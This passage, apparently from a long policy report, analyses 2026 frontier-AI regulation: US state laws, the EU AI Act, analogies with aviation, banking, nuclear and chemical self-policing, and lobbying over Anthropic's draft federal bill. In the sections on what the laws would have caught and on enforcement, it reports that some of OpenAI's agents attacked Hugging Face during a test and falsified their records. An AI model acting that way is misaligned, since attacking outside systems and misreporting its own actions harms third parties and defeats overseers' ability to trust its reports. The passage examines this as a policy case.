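The accord sets no penalty for missing a deadline. Mascellino reports that it creates no regulatory requirements, so no agency can fine a company for ignoring it. A company that falsely claimed to have complied could still face legal action, since the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims and investors can sue a listed company that misleads them. A company that fails to comply but is honest about it doesn't face that risk. Still, a company that has fallen behind is safest if it says so vaguely or says nothing.

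The administration has informal power over AI companies because it buys a great deal of AI. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to use their systems on classified networks, and the administration could make compliance with the accord a condition of such contracts. But in February it used its buying power to punish Anthropic for insisting on its own safety rules, so a lab deciding how seriously to take the accord has to guess which behaviour the government will reward.

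## What binding rules have done, in AI and in other industries

A statute at least removes some of this guesswork for labs, because it lists what the government can punish. Three American states and the European Union have passed statutes that cover frontier models, but only California's and the EU's are in force. So the best evidence on what binding rules achieve still comes from aviation, banking, nuclear power and chemicals.

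### Four laws on frontier models

| Law | Models covered | Main duties | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Over 10^26 FLOP; most duties apply only if the developer's revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, report incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same | Much the same, but report incidents within 72 hours, register with the state and pay its costs | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | From 1 January 2027 |
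| Illinois, SB 315 | The same | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | From 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| EU, AI Act | All general-purpose models; stricter duties presumed above 10^25 FLOP | For all: technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data. For the strict tier: testing, reducing risks, reporting serious incidents and security | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026; models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 |

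The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copy long passages of the California law almost word for word, including its definition of a catastrophe. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the result as a common state-level model. Lawmakers say the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, Capitol News Illinois, 2026), so a big developer can hardly avoid them.

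Under the text of California's law in AGORA, a large developer must send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any catastrophic risk it has assessed from models it uses internally. It may not make materially false statements about that risk, though a reasonable mistake made in good faith is not a violation. The law also protects employees responsible for safety who report dangers. If such an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

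New York's legislature first passed a much tougher bill, in June 2025. It would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, she complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She and the legislature had agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's law, and she signed the new version on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, still calls other parts a "marked departure" from California's law. For instance, a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write rules and consider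 further reporting requirements, while California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power.

Illinois added an annual audit. A large developer must hire an auditor with no financial interest in it, let the auditor read unredacted documents, and publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the law, and thus with its own framework, but not whether its models are safe. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

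The European penalties are much larger than the states'. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, a 3% fine is $600 million, while a first violation in any of the three states costs at most $1 million, or 0.005% of revenue. Unlike the states, the EU can also evaluate models and restrict access to them. The European Commission gained these powers, along with the power to fine developers, on 2 August (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

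### What the laws would have caught

The attack on Hugging Face does not fit three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in California's law, because those three require death, injury or a catastrophe as the act defines it. Even the theft of a model's weights counts only if someone is hurt.

The remaining category, which Anthropic's framework also includes, is deception. The incident may qualify, because some of OpenAI's agents falsified their records in a test that OpenAI had designed to provoke hacking, not deception. But a lawyer could argue that it doesn't, since the falsification was small and the act requires a materially greater risk of catastrophe. On one reading of the act, strangely, a developer could lawfully keep quiet about hundreds of its agents attacking another company. The public can't find out whether OpenAI filed a report, because the act exempts incident reports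 from public records requests. Anonymised summaries are due from 2027, but there are so few developers that the summaries will either identify the company or contain very little.

The compute threshold leaves a larger gap. The three state laws don't require Anthropic to apply a framework to its many Claude models below 10^26 FLOP, or to report incidents involving them, though California encourages such reports. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definition that contains the threshold, but any change would require legislation. The New York and Illinois laws are about to take effect with the same threshold.

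Europe's lower threshold covers these models, and the Commission can add others it considers equally capable. But the AI Act is a product law. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, the stage when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. California's law, though weaker, applies earlier, because it requires a framework to cover the internal use of frontier models.

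### Enforcement and cost so far

The EU has cautiously begun to use its powers. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to fine them. The office has also opened complaints channels for the public and for companies that build on general-purpose models, and a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

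When a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before. A month later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) still described a first test of the rules. No fine has become public, and nobody knows yet whether the Commission would withdraw a model that millions of Europeans use.

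California's law has led to at least one public accusation. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI said that it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. No penalty has become public. The dispute shows a weakness in holding companies to frameworks they write themselves, since a vague framework is easier to comply with.

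There is no good figure for the cost of compliance. California's legislature noted in its act that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so the added cost for them is probably small. New York and Illinois will charge developers for administering their laws, which should show what the states spend. For Europe, the best-known numbers are 2021 forecasts about a different part of the AI Act, the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring. The Commission expected a developer to spend €6,000 to €7,000 on a system worth €170,000. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the act, predicted that the rules would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Nobody can check either figure yet, because the EU has postponed these rules to December 2027 and August 2028.

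So far legislators have found it quite easy to soften AI rules. New York rewrote its act before it took effect, and the EU delayed the most demanding part of its own. This is some evidence against the best argument for waiting, that a bad law is hard to remove. But both changes came before the rules applied, and a law may be harder to change once an agency and a compliance industry have grown up around it.

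### What executives predicted

California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, and hire outside auditors each year. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of the computation used for training, and 30% for repeated violations.

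OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, warned in August 2024 that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Meta said the bill would discourage companies from releasing open models. Also in August, Amodei judged that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he wasn't certain.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, so nobody can test predictions about its effects. SB 53 is a poor substitute for that test. It followed the report of an expert group that Newsom convened after the veto, and a California Assembly committee analysis describes it as taking a "light-touch approach". During its passage, lawmakers dropped compulsory audits and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. OpenAI and Anthropic have stayed in San Francisco under SB 53, but that is weak evidence that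 they would have stayed under SB 1047. Moving would not have helped them much anyway, because SB 1047 covered models offered in California wherever a company trained them.

Newsom made one 2024 prediction that does look good now. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Anthropic's models below the threshold suggest he was right about computation. Yet a year later he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

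The predictions about Europe can be checked a little better. Despite Altman's warning in 2023, OpenAI stayed in the EU and later signed the code of practice, so the most charitable reading is that he was bargaining. In July 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, refused to sign the code and predicted that it would throttle the development and deployment of frontier models in Europe. His prediction is harder to judge, because some AI products have reached Europeans late but companies often blamed privacy or competition law. Europe also had few frontier labs before the act, so their scarcity isn't evidence against the act. A fair test would compare release dates in Europe and America before and after August 2025, product by product.

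Huang also made a prediction, telling reporters in Washington in December 2025 that state-by-state regulation would bring the AI industry to a halt. California's transparency law took effect weeks later, and the industry had one of the fastest years in its history. His prediction has failed only for the mild laws that states have passed, since he was worried about fifty conflicting regimes rather than a single transparency law.

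### The attempts to displace state law

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a large budget bill. The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Supporters tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill and failed. On 11 December President Trump issued an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also told the Commerce Department to list the state AI laws it found burdensome and withhold some broadband money from states that had them.

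Hochul signed the RAISE Act days later (National Law Review). The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move of this kind since then, and its position is the title of a 2026 Broadband Breakfast article, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*. EPIC is right about the president, who can't repeal a state's law by order. An agency can override state law only if Congress has given it that power. A court could still strike down a state AI law, for example because it burdens interstate commerce too heavily, so the lawsuits are a more serious threat than the order.

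In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated the House draft that would suspend state laws for three years. According to Roll Call, a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. On 23 July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its first cosponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill covers risk-management frameworks, model cards, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers. These are close to what Illinois requires. On transparency and audits, the two parties' negotiators and the states disagree less about the duties than about who should impose them.

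By early December 2026 Congress had not passed any of this, and unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January. When he signed the Illinois law, Governor JB Pritzker said Congress and the president ought to be passing something similar, the Daily Herald reported. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to outlast the midterm elections, though they think a federal standard is now possible.

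All three state laws already let a developer meet their incident-reporting duties by following a federal standard that is at least as strict, once the state has recognised it. Illinois will recognise a federal standard only if the standard also requires equivalent audits. Congress could therefore spare companies duplicate reports without overriding any state law.

### Aviation: who does the checking

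Amodei uses the Federal Aviation Administration as his model, and his critics can point to its worst recent failure. Before an airline can fly a new type of aircraft, the FAA must approve the design. After the manufacturer applies, the agency decides which safety standards the design must meet, and the two agree on how the manufacturer will show that it meets them, using calculations, ground tests and test flights. Once the manufacturer has done so, the agency issues a type certificate. It separately approves the factory, and each finished aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate. A failure that would destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable", which FAA guidance defines as a chance of about one in a billion per flight hour.

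The FAA has never had enough engineers to check all this itself, so Congress lets it delegate. Employees paid by the manufacturer examine designs on the FAA's behalf. At Boeing, about 1,500 people did this work, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported that by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing.

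The MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down without the pilot's command. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail's horizontal stabiliser at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5, and some of the FAA's key engineers didn't know. MCAS acted on the reading of a single sensor. Boeing assumed that pilots would react to a malfunction within about four seconds, although one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic.

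The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. A faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the MAX only after the second crash and kept it grounded for 20 months.

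A government certificate doesn't make a product safe, and someone who shares Huang's view can cite this case as proof. But the usual alternative is for the manufacturer to check its own work, and the problem at Boeing was too much of that. In an internal survey in 2016, 39% of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA said they had felt undue pressure. In 2020 Congress responded by giving the agency more control over these employees and making it a violation for a manufacturer to interfere with them. Congress kept delegation because the FAA still couldn't do the work alone.

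The Boeing case also raises a problem for Amodei's position. AI regulators would depend on developers for knowledge even more than the FAA depends on Boeing, and developers change their models more often than Boeing changed MCAS. The state laws also delegate more than the FAA did, because under SB 53 a lab writes the standard as well as checking itself against it, whereas Boeing checked its aircraft against the government's standard.

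The system's longer record is excellent. From February 2009 to January 2025, no accident on a US passenger airline killed more than one person. Certification is only part of the reason, because pilot training, air traffic control and independent crash investigations also improved. AI has no equivalent of independent crash investigations, apart from invited visits such as METR's at OpenAI.

### Banking: supervisors who stay

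The embedded evaluators that Amodei wants resemble resident bank examiners. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has for decades stationed teams of examiners at the largest ones. They read internal reports, question managers and follow the bank's decisions throughout the year. When they find a weakness, they formally demand that the bank fix it. If the bank doesn't comply, the agency can fine it, restrict its business or remove its managers.

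There is decent evidence that closer supervision reduces risk at banks. A 2020 study by Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared banks of similar size that received different amounts of supervision. Federal Reserve supervisors give extra attention to the largest banks in each of the system's twelve districts, so a bank that ranks near the top of its district gets more supervision than a bank of the same size in a district with many larger banks. The more closely supervised banks made less risky loans and had steadier earnings, and they didn't grow more slowly or earn less. That last result supports Huang's belief that safety and business success are compatible, but outside supervisors with legal powers were partly responsible for the safety of these banks.

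Silicon Valley Bank shows how the method fails when examiners have access and power but act too slowly. When the bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that its supervisors hadn't grasped how vulnerable the bank was and hadn't pushed hard enough on the problems they did find.

Anthropic's embedded evaluators have a bank examiner's access but can't order the lab to do anything, so they depend on publicity. Their one advantage is that they can publish at least some of what they see, while bank examiners must keep most findings secret to avoid starting a run on the bank. But a lab could dismiss its evaluators, which a bank can't do to its examiners. Making the evaluators' presence compulsory, as Amodei proposes, would fix that problem even if the law gave them no other authority.

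### Self-policing with and without a regulator

American nuclear power is probably the best case for letting an industry police itself. After the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within the year. Its teams, which include engineers borrowed from other operators, spend about two weeks at a plant and grade it. INPO reads out the grades at a private meeting of chief executives, so those whose plants do poorly have to face their peers. Plants with poor grades also pay more for insurance.

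Reactor safety improved a great deal. Unplanned emergency shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to one or two by 1990. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission was also tightening its rules over those years, so INPO doesn't deserve all the credit.

INPO also needed that regulator to make its peer pressure effective. In his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, the political scientist Joseph Rees described how INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Commission shut the plant after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board how bad the company's management was, and the chairman and the president soon left.

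Rees took his title from the belief among operators that another serious accident anywhere would turn the public against every plant. Federal law also gave them a financial reason to care about each other's safety, because after a large accident every reactor's operator has to contribute to the damages. AI labs share the worry about public opinion to some extent, since OpenAI's accident increased the pressure on all of them, but they don't have to pay for each other's accidents. Most nuclear operators in the 1980s were also regional monopolies that lost no customers by helping one another, whereas a lab that shares its best safety methods may help a rival catch up.

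The chemical industry tried self-policing with much weaker sanctions. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American industry's trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1988 and made it a condition of membership. Companies promised to follow codes on pollution, accident prevention and dealing with neighbours. During the 1990s the association did not publish individual companies' performance or expel any company for falling short.

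Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in a 2000 paper, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. They used the government's inventory of toxic releases to follow roughly 3,600 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business, and then compared how fast members and non-members improved.

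Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to join the programme. The industry got cleaner, but after the programme began, members improved no faster than non-members, and by some measures more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, since a company can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work it requires.

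The study can't prove that membership slowed companies' improvement. Companies that joined already differed from those that didn't, and public pressure after Bhopal may have pushed non-members to improve too. But in 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger used later data and a method meant to correct for who chose to join. They estimated that the programme raised members' toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside it.

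A companion paper published the same year found that Responsible Care reduced accidents by about three a year for every hundred plants, or roughly 69%. Both results make sense if companies take the most care to prevent harms to themselves. An explosion destroys the company's plant and kills its staff, while neighbours breathe most of the pollution. By that logic, a voluntary AI programme should work fairly well against failures that embarrass a lab or damage its systems, but badly against dangers that fall on strangers, which are the dangers on Anthropic's list.

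The White House accord looks more like Responsible Care than INPO, because it has no sanctions and no regulator backing it. But it requires outside auditors from the start, while the chemical industry added them only in the 2000s.

### Where frontier AI is different

There are only about five frontier developers, so a government could put inspectors in every one, which it could never do with 3,600 chemical plants. But an agency that regulates so few companies depends heavily on each of them, and its staff will often be thinking about a future job at one. Researchers will also find it nearly impossible to repeat a study like King and Lenox's, since five labs are too few for a statistical comparison of those that follow a rule with those that don't. Evidence about AI rules will come mostly from single cases such as the Hugging Face attack, and both sides will be able to dispute what each case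 means.

AI also changes much faster than the products in these comparisons. Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX in January 2012 and waited five years for approval, whereas AI labs replace their best models several times a year. New York's legislature passed its act in June 2025, but the duties begin about 18 months later and will cover models that nobody had trained when it voted. Illinois's auditors won't start until 2028. Legislators can write duties that don't depend on particular models, as all three states did, but somebody else has to decide what those duties mean for each new model. New York gave that job partly to an office that can write rules, while California left it mostly to the companies.

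Aircraft engineers can calculate a chance of failure per flight hour, although the result will be wrong if the assumptions behind it are wrong, as happened with MCAS. Bank examiners can measure a bank's capital. Frontier models have no accepted measure of safety, so an AI agency couldn't copy the FAA's one-in-a-billion standard. It could copy rules that don't need such a measure, including on-site access for inspectors, a duty to report changes and the power to stop a product after an accident. Those may be the most useful parts of the aviation and banking systems, since the FAA and Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors failed largely because they didn't know about a change or didn't act on what they knew.

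Frontier AI can do harm before anyone sells it, as OpenAI's prototype did. Huang has compared an unready AI system to an aircraft engine that isn't ready for release, but aviation law applies before a product is sold. A prototype aircraft needs an experimental certificate from the FAA before its first test flight, and the agency can limit where the aircraft flies and who may be on board. Even a small university reactor needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. None of the four AI laws requires a developer to get permission before testing a dangerous model, and none sets its own standard for how well the developer must contain one.

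## Lobbying, commercial interest and the charge of regulatory capture

The state laws probably require so little of developers partly because the industry lobbied against stricter versions. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that legislators weakened SB 53 after tech companies lobbied them. But people usually direct the charge of regulatory capture at companies that ask for rules. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". A company that gets a duty removed from a bill is also shaping regulation to its own advantage, so companies that oppose rules have to answer the charge too.

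### How a company can gain from being regulated

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because the state can do things for them that they can't do themselves, such as keeping out new competitors. A rule doesn't have to mention competitors to have this effect. Suppose a safety law costs every developer $20 million a year for testers, auditors and lawyers, whatever its size. The burden as a share of revenue is

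burden = $20 million / revenue

A cost of $20 million a year is 20% of revenue for a company that takes in $100 million, which could easily put it out of business. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, it is 0.04%, or about three and a half hours of sales. The large company may come out ahead, because if the law drives away enough rivals to raise its revenue by a tenth of one percent, it takes in an extra $50 million.

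Exempting small companies removes the worst of this problem. If the law applies only above $500 million in revenue, the cost is at most 4% of revenue. The exemption creates a smaller problem at the threshold. A company that keeps 10% of its revenue as profit would need another $200 million in sales to recover the $20 million, so some companies would stay just below the threshold or sell themselves to a bigger company. Legislators could avoid this by phasing in the duties.

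Some evidence suggests the effect is real. After the EU's data protection law took effect in May 2018, Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites quickly cut the number of outside technology suppliers they used by about 15%. The supplier market became about 17% more concentrated, because websites tended to drop small suppliers and keep Google. The number of suppliers websites used recovered by the end of that year, so part of the effect was temporary.

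Large companies also know most about the rules, and legislators often have to ask them for help. In 2013 *The New York Times* reported that more than 70 of the 85 lines of a House bill on derivatives trading reflected Citigroup's recommendations. Congress would struggle without such help on AI because in 1995 it closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on technical subjects.

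An incumbent can use this influence to make a law more burdensome for its rivals or less burdensome for itself. Critics have accused Anthropic of both over the same text.

### The draft bill that Anthropic took to Congress

On 16 October 2026, *Politico* reported that Anthropic had been quietly showing congressional offices a draft federal bill on frontier AI safety (Reuters, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*, 2026). An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed this and said the bill "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026).

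The many reports from that autumn almost certainly concern one document. Sacks attacked it on X the next day as a "new Anthropic-written safety bill". Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, told critics on X over the following days that "a version" had reached the press, so the wording may have varied from office to office. The House draft that Roll Call covered in June, which became the FRONTIER Act, is a different text. Sacks criticised a 10^25 FLOP threshold again on 30 November, but this was after Amodei's new essay, and he may not have meant the October draft.

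The draft is weaker in several places than what Anthropic had published four months earlier.

| | Published framework, June 2026 | Draft bill, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Government ratings, with random assignment in high-stakes cases | Evaluators register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves; the lab may pay them |
| Stopping a model | An agency can act if an evaluator finds a significant risk of catastrophe | Commerce must persuade a federal court that the risk is foreseeable and imminent |
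| State law | Gives way only to an equally strong federal regime | Gives way on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |
| Later changes | Congress should be ready to tighten the rules quickly | Commerce can't set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe |

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which sets requirements for evaluators. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors without such requirements would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The draft forbids payment that depends on an evaluation's result, but evaluators who want to be rehired would still have an incentive to report what the client wants to hear.

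An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports Bullock. Factories there had long chosen and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In 2013 Esther Duflo and three colleagues published a trial in which they assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a common fund and checked a sample of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and the factories then polluted less. The draft therefore left out a protection that Anthropic already knew about.

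The rules for stopping a model drew even more anger. They apply only to harm that comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and that exceeds $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths or serious injuries. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, adds that no other federal agency or official could suspend a model. The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator, and would have to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the draft made him "viscerally angry" and pointed out that it does not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving a dangerous model in use.

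Anthropic had already listed going to court first as an option in June. The bigger change is the word "imminent". A model that could give a weapons project slow, steady help over two years might never meet that test, even though preventing such help is one of the main reasons to have the law.

Cimino defended the court's role, saying he wanted judges to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over urgent workplace dangers, but also wanted protection against abuse of "substantial" power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that workplace dangers are ordinary, and that even there officials can get a temporary court order without warning the employer. He thinks the government should be able to take a frontier model down first and argue afterwards, because some AI failures can't be undone. He says it has already done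 this once, to Anthropic's Fable 5, without proper procedure and with lasting damage to relations with American allies.

That history helps explain the draft. Anthropic has faced arbitrary government action, so it would naturally want courts to be able to check the government. Its fear is legitimate, but a law based on one company's bad experience with one administration may protect the public poorly under the next.

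### The preemption clause and the retreat

Anthropic's draft mostly resembles the FRONTIER Act on state law. Both would displace the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois while leaving child safety law alone. But Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that it probably makes a court order against a dangerous model harder to get than it is today. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing group, objected that if Congress overrides state safety laws, it should at least create a federal system that can change over time.

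Hashim approves of parts of Anthropic's text. He prefers it to the FRONTIER Act on company security, and credits it with provisions for handling containment failures and automated AI research. A company hoping only to escape regulation would have had little reason to add those provisions.

Within days Cimino promised to rewrite the preemption language. He said Anthropic wanted the states to keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating whether a lab can shut down its own models. He also said the damage threshold, which came from California law, probably needed to be reconsidered. He said the draft left out limits on pace because Amodei's ideas about them were so new that staff were still working out whether they could turn those ideas into law.

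On 7 December Amodei gave his own account, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. He said that some congressional offices had asked for language reflecting Anthropic's approach, and that his team had gone beyond its task by producing a complete document with overly broad preemption. He did not consider the text a proper bill yet, and admitted he had never read it. He added that Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed.

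This is believable, since chief executives don't read everything their staff send out. It is also hard to reconcile with what happened in October, when the spokesperson called the text a bill and described its contents as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". By then, Amodei had published three long essays on what Congress should do. If the one document that could become law went out without his reading it, legislators have reason to give his essays less weight and his staff's drafts more. He now plans to join the lobbying himself, at state and federal level.

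Anthropic had made a similar request in July 2024, when it urged California's legislators to narrow SB 1047 so that the state would mostly penalise developers after a catastrophe instead of enforcing safety standards beforehand. Amodei's stated views have changed considerably since then, but the draft suggests that his company's lobbying changed more slowly.

### Would it catch startups?

Sacks, by contrast, warned in a post of 17 October that the bill as written "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". The post, headed "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?", accepted that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

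The word "eventually" is the important one, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Nvidia's H100 chip, announced in 2022, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. Reaching the threshold then takes

10^25 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds

or about 7 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that costs $14 million, which a well-funded startup can already afford. If the price of computation halves every two and a half years, the same run will cost $3.5 million in five years. Sacks is right that a fixed line at 10^25 will catch more and more companies if the law has no other test.

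Anthropic's June framework also sets a minimum for revenue or research spending. With that minimum in the statute, cheaper computation wouldn't bring a startup under the law until it had become a large business. Sacks's warning could still come true if a later draft dropped the minimum, so startups have more reason to watch that clause than the number of operations.

Anthropic's request that Congress set the lower threshold of 10^25 operations also counts against the theory that the company wants rules only for others, because that threshold would regulate its own products. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan has written that most of the company's 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 operations to train, so a threshold at that level would miss them.

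When Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in 2025, Amodei answered that tens of thousands of startups were its customers and that damaging them would make no sense. His answer leaves out startups that train their own models and so compete with Anthropic. High compliance costs would push these companies to build on Claude instead, making them customers.

*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on an approval regime. Liability avoids the fixed-cost problem, because a company owes damages only if it causes harm. But it works worst for companies like a startup with a $14 million model and few other assets, which could pay for very little of the harm that a dangerous model might do.

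### Who profits from which rule

Anthropic went public in November 2026, so its executives now answer to shareholders as well as pursuing the company's stated mission. Karpf observes that Anthropic was leading the race when it asked for a slowdown, and was preparing to tell investors about a $30 trillion market. A slowdown that keeps the companies in their current order benefits the leader. Rules that require what Anthropic already does would cost its rivals more than they cost Anthropic. Warnings can also work as advertising, because describing a model as too powerful to release makes it seem worth paying for.

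However, some of what Amodei asks for would hurt his company. A waiting period before using a much stronger model for research would most hold back whichever company has the strongest model. Anthropic also wants penalties that rise with revenue, and it opposes any weakening of liability.

Nvidia's interest is at least as plain. It sells the chips on which most developers train and run their models, so rules that make its customers train less or delay training reduce its sales. In 2025 it lobbied against the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Congress left the measure out of that year's defence bill. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, describes an open letter that Nvidia organised in July 2026 against restrictions on models with published weights. Such models let thousands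 of companies run AI on their own chips. Anthropic, which has never released such a model and loses customers to them, didn't sign. OpenAI and Google signed, but not until days after the letter came out.

Even Huang's support for safety testing is good for business, because he expects the computing power used for evaluation to grow tenfold and Nvidia would sell much of it. But some of his commercial interests conflict, because Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. If Amodei's rules really did give Anthropic control of the market, Nvidia would share in the gains.

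OpenAI's private lobbying differed from its public statements early on. While Altman toured the world in 2023 calling for AI regulation, *TIME* published a paper that OpenAI had sent to EU officials the year before, in which it argued that its general-purpose models should not automatically count as high-risk under the AI Act. OpenAI's June 2026 plan would spare it separate state rules on frontier safety and let developers make the final decision on releases, both of which would save it money. Meta has spent heavily on open models and would benefit from rules that apply to uses instead of developers, which is roughly what Zuckerberg has proposed.

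Sacks has interests too. He co-founded Craft Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests in startups, and in late 2025 *The New York Times* counted more than 400 companies with ties to AI among his and his firm's holdings. He is no more a neutral observer than Amodei, though he may be right that public fear of AI is "becoming a panic", as he said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

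Nearly every participant favours rules that would make him or his company richer, so checking whether someone would profit from the rules he supports can't show which side is captured.

### Money in the 2026 elections

According to federal disclosures, Meta spent about $26 million on lobbying in 2025, Nvidia about $5 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI about $3 million each. These totals cover every subject a company lobbied on, so Meta's includes a lot of lobbying on privacy and child safety.

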